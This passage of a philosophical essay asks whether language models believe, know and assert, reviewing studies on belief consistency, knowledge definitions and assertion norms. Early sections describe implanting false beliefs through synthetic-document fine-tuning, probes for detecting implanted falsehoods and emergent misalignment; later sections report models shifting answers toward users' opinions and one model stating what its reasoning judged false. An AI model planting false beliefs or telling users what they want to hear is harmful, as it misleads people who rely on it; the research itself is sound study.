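In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false facts and then measured how deep the belief went. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they usually bake them at 350°F. The researchers compared three methods. The first was to state the false fact as persuasively as possible in a system prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, was to change selected parameters directly. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, was to train the model further on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

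The researchers wanted the model to do more than repeat the sentence about cakes, so they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also put pressure on the model by telling it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and by having a second model argue with it over four turns.

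The system prompt and training on synthetic documents both usually led the model to use the false fact in related tasks, while mechanistic editing mostly did not. Under pressure, models given only the prompt often retracted the claim, while those trained on the documents usually kept asserting it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Slocum and colleagues also tested longer reasoning, using a different model, and found that it made almost no difference.

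The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Its responses were therefore incoherent in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. An interpretationist also couldn't clearly say whether the model believes the law, because attributing that belief to it predicts how it solves physics problems but not how it corrects the text.

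An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, even when the claims came only from a prompt. Prompted models often dropped those claims when challenged, so the probe alone would have overstated how deeply they believed them. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on examples of implanted falsehoods to detect others. It detected most of them, but not the most plausible claims that models had learned from synthetic documents. Detecting a claim did not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of those words.

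### Believing and playing a part

Language models are also good at playing characters. A model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing about DNA. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether such a model starts to treat Darwin's beliefs as true. They used 15 historical characters, ten of them real. For each, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

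They gave some models only a prompt or a few biographical facts and fine-tuned others. The lighter fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, also trains the model on descriptions of itself written in character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

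The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The probe scale puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1. The first column of figures shows how far training moved the false claims towards 1. The other two show how often the model still affirmed a false claim after being told that many experts disagreed, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

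| Training | Shift on probe scale | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning as a character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned models were tested on different claims from the others. Their probe figure comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the behavioural figures cover a wider range of statements. The comparison is therefore rough, but light fine-tuning clearly changed the model's output much more than what it treated as true. When challenged, the model still stood by true statements from the character's era 64.9% of the time.

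Open Character Training is harder to classify. The model defended the character's false beliefs about as stubbornly as the misaligned model defended its own, yet its probe scores moved less than half as far. An interpretationist would be inclined to say it believed them. Someone who looks for an internal representation of truth would hesitate, though the probe might be missing something. In the lightly fine-tuned models, the two kinds of evidence agreed to some extent, because the models were more likely to defend statements that scored higher on the probe.

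### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

The most direct test of interpretationism so far comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single number, the model's degree of belief, could predict many different answers about the same case. They used nine models and three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each kind:

- From a patient's profile, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
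- From the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to expose secret enemies among them, is a particular player a werewolf?
- From the materials of a social science experiment, did one group of participants score higher on average than the other?

They collected 16 outputs for every case. Three were judgments of likelihood: a number, a choice on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. For four others, they told the model to act if the probability was above a stated threshold. For another four, they offered it a bet, and for the last four, they specified how much worse it would be to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm.

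Smolin and Wilder designed the last twelve so that they matched in threes. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), so the bet is worth taking when

*p* ≥ 1/(*r* + 1).

With *r* = 4 the threshold is 20%, so a model that gives the patient a 25% chance of having the disease should take that bet. It should also screen the patient if the stated threshold is 20%, or if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. With *r* = 2 the threshold rises to 33.3%, and the model should decline the bet and choose not to screen under either of the other two framings.

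Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one degree of belief, *z*, which influences all 16 outputs. For each decision *j* they used the formula

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(*z*), with β_j > 0,

where logit(*p*) stands for log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The two constants fix the level of belief at which the model says yes half the time, and a larger β_j makes the switch from no to yes sharper. If that level is 20% and *z* is 30%, a model with β_j = 1 says yes about 63% of the time, and one with β_j = 5 about 94% of the time. The simplicity of the formula is important, since a sufficiently flexible one could squeeze any behaviour at all into a single number.

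They estimated the constants from one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Using two numbers per case instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions.

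The best models remained predictable when the researchers estimated the constants from two kinds of case and two styles of question, then tested them on the third kind and the third style. Asking such a model for a probability was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were less consistent, and they often required a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This gap largely disappeared in the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

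### What would persuade a sceptic

For an interpretationist, these results are strong evidence that the best models have beliefs, at least about cases like these. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

A sceptic who thinks of beliefs as internal representations can point out that the 16 answers came from separate runs, and that the model wrote out its reasoning anew in each. The answers may agree because the model has one representation of how likely the disease is, or because it reaches similar conclusions from the same patient profile in several different ways. Researchers cannot tell which from the model's behaviour, and probes have not yet found the single, uniform representation of truth that would settle it.

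Other sceptics would object that the test is too easy. A hospital's risk calculator, which works out a probability from a patient's profile and applies whatever threshold it is given, would be perfectly consistent about kidney disease, but hardly anyone would say that it believes the patient is ill. Interpretationists can reply that the calculator does only one thing, whereas a language model reaches and applies its estimates in medicine, in games of deception and in social science. This difference makes belief a much more useful notion for predicting language models than for predicting calculators. But predictability across more subjects will not persuade a sceptic who thinks that belief takes more than being predictable in this way.

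Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models clearly have internal representations of the world. But in their view, having beliefs also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results make these dispositions look more stable than they once did, though only in one-off decisions, not in long tasks that involve planning. Cappelen and Dever argue that anything that can answer questions and make suggestions as chatbots do has beliefs.

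### The model, the conversation or the persona

If there is a belief that the patient is ill, something must hold it. The holder could be the model, whose weights are the same in every conversation, or the particular conversation, or the persona the model has adopted.

Smolin and Wilder tested the first two possibilities with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither of them among today's strongest models. For each of 30 cases in each subject, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. The passage typically accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case, whereas it would have accounted for none if only the weights mattered. Answers that followed one passage still helped predict those that followed another, so the conversations had a good deal in common.

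Two conversations with the same chatbot can run at the same moment and reach different conclusions without ever affecting each other, whereas a doctor who reaches different estimates for the same patient on two different days has changed their mind. It seems most natural to say that the model believes what it would say in almost any conversation, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that an estimate that depends on the reasoning in one conversation belongs to that conversation.

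It is less clear whether personas have beliefs. Someone who attributes a belief in the aether to a model lightly trained to speak as Darwin will predict its first answer correctly but will usually be wrong about its response to a challenge, because the model often takes the claim back while still speaking as Darwin. Similarly, in the moon landing case, the system prompt led Claude Mythos 5.1 to say something that its own reasoning had identified as false. In both cases the persona seems to be a part that the model is playing. After Open Character Training, however, the Llama model also denied modern facts that its character could not have known, 37.5 percentage points more often than before. That training changed the weights used in every conversation, so it is hard to say that the persona believes one thing and the model another.

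## Whether a language model can know something

Someone who decides by coin toss that Madrid is the capital of Spain has a true belief but not knowledge. Even if language models have beliefs, and most of those beliefs are true, they may not know anything. Whether they do depends on what knowledge requires beyond true belief.

A familiar proposal is that knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough, and philosophers have since invented many cases like his. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) retell one in *Defining Knowledge*. John looks at a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep. A real sheep is in the field but hidden from his view, so his belief that there is a sheep in the field is true. He has a good reason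 for this belief, but he is right only by luck.

A chatbot can be lucky in the same way. Suppose a user asks who won a village election, and the chatbot searches the web and finds a spoof news report. Whoever wrote the spoof picked García as the winner at random, and García did win. The chatbot gives a true answer and can cite a source, but few people would say it knows who won.

### One answer and five definitions

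Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. They tried several of the tests on a small model, Llama 3 8B, to see whether it knew that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. When asked to explain step by step, it correctly described how platypuses count as mammals despite lacking some of the usual features.

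| Knowledge is | What a model must do | Llama 3 on platypuses |
|---|---|---|
| true belief that fits with everything else believed | believe the proposition and all that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | fails, because of its answers about eggs |
| justified true belief | believe the proposition and have a sound rationale for it | passes |
| a basic state | have the proposition in its "knowledge bank" | passes, if the bank holds whatever the model outputs |
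| belief that comes from intellectual virtue | believe the proposition only because it aims at the truth | unclear, since nobody has an agreed test |
| belief that leads to correct predictions | believe the proposition and be right, most of the time, about relevant things that follow from it | passes |

The definition that Llama 3 fails is too strict for people as well. Under it, anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has thought of. The contradiction about eggs is also less serious than it looks. People who say mammals don't lay eggs usually mean that mammals generally don't, and a zoologist might say the same.

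The idea that knowledge is a basic state comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks that nobody can break it down into belief plus something else. He instead explains belief in terms of knowledge. To believe that a tree is a sequoia is, roughly, to act as if one knew it. A "knowledge bank" captures little of this, because a store can contain falsehoods and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson's argument suggests that persistence is a better test. A burglar who knows there is a diamond in the house will search all night, whereas one who only believes it, even correctly, may give up at the first misleading clue. By this standard, a chatbot that abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects is not behaving as if it knows the answer.

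Linda Zagzebski, who defends the virtue account, gives the example of a judge who follows impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. The judge was virtuous and got the right result, but not because of the virtue. Fierro and colleagues require that a model's belief be "motivated only by truthfulness". This requirement is hard to reconcile with training that rewards answers people like, and it would also deny knowledge to a student who learned about platypuses only to pass an exam.

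A milder version of the virtue account requires only that the success be due to the knower's own abilities. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) draws on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who counts memory and reasoning among these abilities, along with acquired virtues such as conscientiousness and humility. Pritchard thinks people cannot hand the acquired virtues over to technology, because those virtues take motivation, effort and reflection. Llama 3's answer about platypuses could plausibly be credited to something like memory, but it is much harder to credit to conscientiousness, which involves wanting the truth.

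Fierro and colleagues also polled 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition drew the most agreement, from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. Justified true belief came next among philosophers, at 47%. Asked whether language models know anything now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, said that language models could know something in theory. The poll is from 2024, so it concerned much weaker models than today's. Only 22% of the philosophers denied that anything non-human can know, which suggests that their resistance is not to machines or animals as such.

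### Reliability without reasons

Reliabilism, the view that suits language models best, is not among the five definitions. According to its best-known defender, Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and memory can therefore justify the beliefs of a child who has never wondered whether they are reliable. Similarly, a model that nearly always answers basic zoology questions correctly would be justified in believing that platypuses are mammals, even if it cannot give a reason.

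Internalists disagree because they think a belief is justified only by reasons that its holder can access. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but not the internalist one. Hila uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which is true belief from a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which also requires an awareness of why the process can be trusted. Hila thinks that language models have something like animal knowledge but that they pass on what people have already worked out, without access to the reasons why it is well founded and without being able to evaluate evidence for themselves.

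One objection is that chatbots often give reasons for their answers, as Llama 3 did when it explained about platypuses. An internalist can reply that an explanation written on request may be unrelated to why the model gave its answer. That worry is fair, but it applies to people too. Most adults who know that platypuses are mammals have forgotten where they learned it and would make up their reasons on the spot. Hila allows people to rely on others for most of what they believe, provided they assess how reliable their sources are. A chatbot that compares several sources before answering does at least part of that assessment.

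The claim that models only pass on human knowledge became less plausible in 2026, when language models proved many theorems that nobody had proved before. Hila could still say that such a result becomes knowledge only when people have understood the reasoning, but the Riemann hypothesis is a hard case for that view.

### Which success rate counts

Reliabilists have to say how reliable a process is, and the answer depends on which cases they count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 98% of common questions correctly and 60% of obscure ones, and that 80% of the questions people ask are common. Its overall rate is

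0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.784 + 0.120 = 0.904,

or 90.4%. Now the model correctly names the second mayor of a small town. If the relevant process is "answering questions", it is right about nine times in ten, and perhaps the model knows. If the process is "answering obscure questions", it is wrong four times in ten, and the model probably does not know. Statisticians call the choice of group the reference-class problem, and philosophers call this version of it the generality problem for reliabilism.

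The overall figure is a poor choice because it depends on what other people ask. If common questions rose to 95% of the total, the model's overall rate would rise to 96.1% even though the model hadn't changed. The model shouldn't count as knowing the mayor's name just because more users are asking about Madrid.

But 60% may not be the right figure either. Suppose that for half of the obscure questions, the model gives the same answer every time it is asked, and 90% of those answers are right. For the other half, its answers vary, and only 30% are right. The average is still 60%, but if the model always names the same mayor, we could now put its reliability at 90%. We could keep dividing the questions until only one is left, asked once. If the model got it right, its success rate would be 100%. Every true belief would then count as perfectly reliable, and we could not use reliabilism to distinguish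 knowledge from a lucky guess.

A better approach is to group answers that the model reaches in the same way. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives a reason to separate common facts from obscure ones. Models trained on text should do well where many stable, overlapping texts describe the same thing, and badly on obscure sources, recent events and exact quantities, where a fluent guess can look just like a remembered fact. If the mayor's name appeared in only one or two training documents, we can infer little about that answer from the model's success with Madrid. Consistent answers may be further evidence of reliability, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time. On the figures given here, the 60% rate is the best starting point, and a user would need specific evidence about the answer to move far from it.

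How the system decides when to decline a question matters too. If the same model answered an obscure question only when its answers were consistent, the answers it gave would be right 90% of the time. Its weights would contain no more facts than before, but a reliabilist would have more reason to say that it knew the facts it stated.

### From answering to knowing

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think people overcomplicate the question of whether a language model can know something. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they imagine a man called Adam who asks Claude for the capital of Spain. Adam accepts that Claude has answered "Madrid" but denies that Claude knows it. They ask how Adam can then tell what anyone knows. Teachers set tests because correct answers show what students know. If a friend can tell us who directed *Pierrot le Fou*, we conclude that the friend knows about French film and ask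 them again next time. Adam is guilty of special pleading if he refuses to draw the same inference about Claude without saying how Claude is different.

They add that knowledge explains success. Claude gets the capital right because it knows some geography, so we can expect it to get other capitals right. If it didn't know any, its correct answers would be a mystery. Cappelen and Dever regard correct answers as strong evidence of knowledge but not a guarantee of it. A critic can defeat that evidence by finding something that knowledge requires and that language models lack.

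Justification is the most serious possible obstacle to a language model's knowing something, since a model cannot look at the world to check what it believes. Cappelen and Dever reply that its training text is its contact with the world, which they compare to "wearing gloves to get a better grip". They suggest that training may give a model evidence in the way that long exposure to English gives speakers a sense of grammar. Speakers can hear that a string of words is ungrammatical without being able to say why, and that feeling is evidence because their exposure to the language has shaped it. Similarly, a model's inclination to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" may be evidence for the model that Ulaanbaatar is the capital. They don't think training is like being told things, because a model at that stage cannot yet understand what it is told. They leave open whether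 a model's training is similar enough to a speaker's exposure to language for the grammar comparison to hold.

Their case is persuasive against Adam, who has no reason to treat Claude differently, but less so against Hila, who does. She can explain Claude's success by its training on reliable text, which made it reliable, and a reliable process gives right answers whether or not anyone calls the result knowledge. Teachers' tests also work partly because students who answer well can usually explain their answers, and because teachers know how students tend to go wrong. The comparison with grammar is also weaker for obscure facts. A model can be as inclined to produce an invented quotation as a real one, so the inclination is good evidence only where it has a good record.

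*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the dispute by assessing a model's outputs without asking whether the model knows anything. On this approach, "The capital of France is Paris" is well supported, while "Your package arrives Tuesday" is unjustified if the system has no tracking data. Such assessments are enough to decide which outputs to trust, but they don't settle whether a model can know something.

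### Keeping up with the facts

The package example shows that a process can be reliable about some things but not others. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if their belief tracks the truth, meaning that they would not believe it if it were false. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely, for whatever makes a system's successes more than luck, and does not offer a theory of knowledge. But the paper's main distinction helps apply Nozick's idea to a language model.

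Reynolds distinguishes corrections that a model inherits from its training text from corrections that can still change its answers. People have measured, argued about and corrected much of what they write, and training can preserve the results. Once training ends, a new discovery cannot change the model's answers unless someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If it comes from a laboratory with calibrated instruments and a log of errors, a change in the sample would change the sentence. The sample has no such effect when a model writes the sentence because similar reports contain such numbers, even if the figure happens to be right.

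The corrections a model inherits from its training text are probably enough for it to know that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. If Mongolia had chosen another capital in 1924, the training text would have reflected that, and the model would have given a different answer. If Mongolia moved its capital tomorrow, a model without search would keep giving the old answer, but it can still know the capital today, just as a hiker who has been out of contact for a week still knows it. But a model without access to current information has nothing that tracks the truth about what is in a sample or where a package is.

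Even a search tool does not guarantee that a system will correct its errors. The system must receive relevant information, detect that it conflicts with the answer, and improve the answer. The check must also be independent enough not to repeat the original error. Running a model ten times on the same question and taking the most common answer may make its answers more consistent, but it adds no new information about the world.

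### Telling knowledge from belief

Other research tests whether models can distinguish what people know from what they merely believe. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false. GPT-4o was correct 98.2% of the time when X was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models also had a weak grasp of the rule that a person can know only what is true.

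According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), the newer models in the study lost only 1.6% in accuracy when the false belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that…". So the models had not simply failed to understand belief. When the false belief was the user's own, they tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, studied this in ten newer or comparable models with public weights, using 1,000 statements from the same benchmark and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points less accurate when the statement was false than when it was true. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate when the statement was false. When the models' written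 reasoning included a check of whether the statement was true, they answered correctly about false beliefs 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when it did not.

Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check the facts. For four common ways of stating a belief, including "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. Telling the models to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can recognise a stated belief but often answer whether it is true instead. They did not test closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so it is unclear how far the problem persists in the strongest systems.

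These failures matter to a user who wants a chatbot to keep track of what a patient or a witness believes. They are weaker evidence about whether the model itself knows things. A dog knows where its food bowl is without understanding the difference between knowledge and belief. The results count against a model only on an account that requires knowers to reflect on their own knowledge, as Hila's does, and Nguyen and Salim's experiment weakens even that evidence.

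### Who knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true?

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that this was "very probably" so (*The Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Many mathematicians came to believe it, and computers confirmed it for trillions of zeros. These mathematicians had a true belief and a good deal of evidence, but hardly any of them would have said they knew it, because knowledge in mathematics normally requires a proof.

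In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann Hypothesis but had found a related result, and it recommended that a human number theorist validate that result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

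A reader who believed the announcement that morning was right. But Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so believing such claims is an extremely unreliable process. Believing claims that come with Lean code from a serious number theorist is a different process with a much better record, so the reference-class problem returns. Torres describes another claim made the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

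The checks took about a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds:

- The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independently written programs accepted the proof, two of which come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

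Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo that finished the same day. Four days later, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

On a reliabilist account, the people who ran these checks knew by 21 November that the hypothesis was true. Alpöge may have known earlier, if Lean had already accepted the code on his own machine. On an internalist account, whether they knew depends on what kind of reasons they needed. Hila writes that nobody can justify a mathematical theorem without understanding its proof, and by that standard perhaps nobody knew. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, a 265-page draft, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. But the checkers could state and defend excellent reasons of another kind. They knew what each program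 tested and why its errors were unlikely to match the others'. Hila's account also allows for people who assess a source carefully when they cannot follow the reasoning themselves. It seems better to say that they knew the hypothesis was true but did not yet understand why.

What Claude knew depends on which version we mean. A version trained before November and asked without a search tool could not have known that a proof existed. The system that worked on the proof with Alpöge is a better candidate, provided that it could run Lean and revise the steps that failed. It would then have had the kind of live correction that Reynolds describes, and could have cited Lean's result as its reason, as the human checkers did. A sceptic who grants that the checkers knew but denies that the system did has to argue that it had no beliefs or that its success was not its own. The sceptic cannot object that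 the system lacked a full human understanding of the proof, because the checkers lacked that too.

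## Whether a chatbot can assert

People can know something without ever saying it, and they can assert things they do not know. So whether a chatbot asserts that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it outputs that sentence is a separate question from whether it knows this, and the answer depends on what an assertion is.

### The same words, asserted or not

To assert something is to claim that it is true, and a person can say a sentence without making that claim. An actor who tells another character that Madrid is the capital of Spain is pretending to assert it. A pupil who reads the sentence from a worksheet is reciting it. A quiz contestant who says "Madrid, but I'm guessing" offers an answer without vouching for it.

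Donald Davidson pointed out that no special word could mark a statement as an assertion, because actors and jokers would use that word too. Presenting something as true isn't enough to make it an assertion either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who guess also do that in some sense. Many philosophers therefore explain assertion by its rules or by the responsibilities it brings.

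A norm of assertion is a rule for when one may assert something. The main candidates are that people should assert only what is true, only what they believe, only what they have good reason to believe, or only what they know. Four cases help to separate them:

- A cat owner tells a friend, "I have a cat at home," unaware that thieves have just taken it.
- Someone looks at a clock that stopped days ago and says that it is 4.35. By luck, it is.
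- Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism but accepts that the evidence favours evolution, tells her pupils that humans evolved from an earlier species.
- Someone believes something on a hunch, asserts it, and happens to be right.

| Case | Truth norm | Belief norm | Justification norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cat | breaks it | keeps it | keeps it | breaks it |
| Stopped clock | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | breaks it |
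| Stella | keeps it | breaks it | keeps it | breaks it |
| Lucky hunch | keeps it | keeps it | breaks it | breaks it |

The first three assertions seem proper and the last does not, which favours the justification norm. Timothy Williamson and others who defend the knowledge norm say that the cat owner broke the rule but has a good excuse. They also point out that it seems wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" based only on the odds, however small the chance of winning. The knowledge norm explains this, since the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost.

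Experiments have not settled which norm governs assertion. In 2013 Turri asked people whether Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, should tell a guest that she owns one. Most said no, which fits the truth and knowledge norms. When later researchers asked whether such an assertion was permissible, most answers fitted the justification norm. Marsili and Wiegmann found that people had taken "should" to be about what would serve Maria's aims.

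A speaker who breaks the norm has still made an assertion, provided the norm applies to that speaker, so a chatbot's false answers do not prove that it cannot assert. If Stella may properly assert what she does not believe, doubts about whether chatbots have beliefs do not immediately rule out proper assertion by a chatbot.

Other philosophers think assertion depends on the responsibilities speakers take on. C. S. Peirce wrote that speakers become liable to penalties if what they assert turns out to be false. For Robert Brandom, they commit themselves to defending the claim against reasonable challenges, and they allow their hearers to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. John MacFarlane adds that they can escape the commitment only by withdrawing the claim, although they may sometimes refer a challenger to whoever told them. The contestant who was only guessing has no duty to defend the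 answer, and can reply "I don't" when asked "How do you know?"

### The case for chatbot assertion

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. One is that the purpose of many chatbot outputs seems to be to inform people. A model with only pretraining continues text, but developers fine-tune chatbots to give correct answers, and people keep using them because the answers are right often enough.

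Chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings, quoting people and writing stories. People already treat some of these outputs as claims and others as fiction. They complain of a hallucination when a chatbot invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not when it invents a character for a short story.

The last reason is that chatbots behave much as people do when they assert something. Unlike a thermometer or a recorded announcement, they can usually explain an answer, defend it, avoid contradicting it in the next sentence, and withdraw it when a user shows it is wrong.

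However, chatbots are less dependable in this respect than most people. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested seven models on 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset. Each statement was presented in three ways, with the user claiming to know that it was correct, claiming to know that it was incorrect, or not knowing. A steady model would give the same verdict every time, but most of the models moved towards the user's opinion. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by over 35% when the user endorsed the true statement and fell by nearly 30% when the user rejected it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, becoming more accurate whichever side the user took.

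Six of the seven models were steadier about statements they had misjudged when the user was neutral than about those they had judged correctly. Lee and Chowdhary compare them to people who know little about a subject but feel sure of themselves. This result counts against the view that chatbots stand by a claim because they have good grounds for it. But six of the seven also tended to be steadier where they had reported more confidence, so their steadiness was not arbitrary.

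The test measured how much a model's verdict depends on the user's opinion, and a sensible person would also give some weight to someone who claims to know better. It provides little evidence about whether chatbots defend what they have said, because every prompt began a new conversation and no model had yet made a claim for the user to challenge.

All seven models are now old. In newer experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues and by Slocum and colleagues, whether and how the researchers had trained a model to make a claim strongly affected how firmly it stood by that claim when challenged. An asserter should keep or drop a claim based on the reasons for and against it, and these models did so only partly.

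### Understanding, belief and intention

Williams and Bayne also collect four objections to chatbot assertion, which concern understanding, attitudes, reading other minds, and norms.

The objection from understanding is that nobody can assert a sentence without understanding it, and that a system trained on text cannot understand words like "red" or "sad". Williams and Bayne answer that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people, for example, partly understand "red" through its connections with other words. Understanding "infinity" or "gene" seems to depend even less on the senses. Many current chatbots also process images and sound.

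Assertion requires more than understanding. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone may understand every word and still assert nothing. According to the objection from attitudes, the speaker lacks the right relation to belief and intention. Liars show that a speaker need not believe what they assert. But the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that assertion depends on "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". If so, an asserter must at least be able to have beliefs and decide what to say.

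The evidence on belief is mixed, and there is less evidence on intention. In 2023 Todd and colleagues found patterns of activity in language models that seem to represent tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish or naming a country's capital. By adding or disrupting such a pattern, they could make a model start or stop doing the task across a wide range of texts. Williams and Bayne think these patterns may serve some of the functions of intentions. They serve only a small part of those functions, because a pattern that makes a model name capitals falls short of an intention to tell a particular person what the capital is.

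### Reading other minds

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice gave an account of meaning that many philosophers apply to assertion. On this account, a speaker who tells someone that it is raining intends the hearer to believe it, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of recognising it. A person who leaves a wet umbrella where a friend will find it may also want the friend to conclude that it is raining, but this is not telling, because the friend can reach that conclusion without recognising the intention. Telling seems to require thinking about other people's minds, and so does assertion if Grice's account fits it.

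Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot do this. A theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to predict behaviour from them. His argument has six steps:

1. Nothing can learn about causes from statistical patterns alone.
2. Language models learn only from statistical patterns, so they do not understand causes.
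3. A theory of mind is a theory about causes. It includes, for example, the principle that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
4. So language models have no theory of mind.
5. Asserting requires an intention about the hearer's beliefs, which takes a theory of mind.
6. So language models cannot assert.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that a day was 71% more likely to bring rain when the local church had held prayers for it within the past month. Perhaps prayer brings rain. The economists who studied the records think instead that droughts led people to pray and that, in that region, rain tended to follow droughts. The correlation is the same either way. In Pearl's notation, the records show that

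P(rain | prayer) > P(rain),

but it does not follow that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain),

where "do" means that somebody intervenes and makes the prayer happen. To get from the first to the second, a learner has to start with some assumptions about causes.

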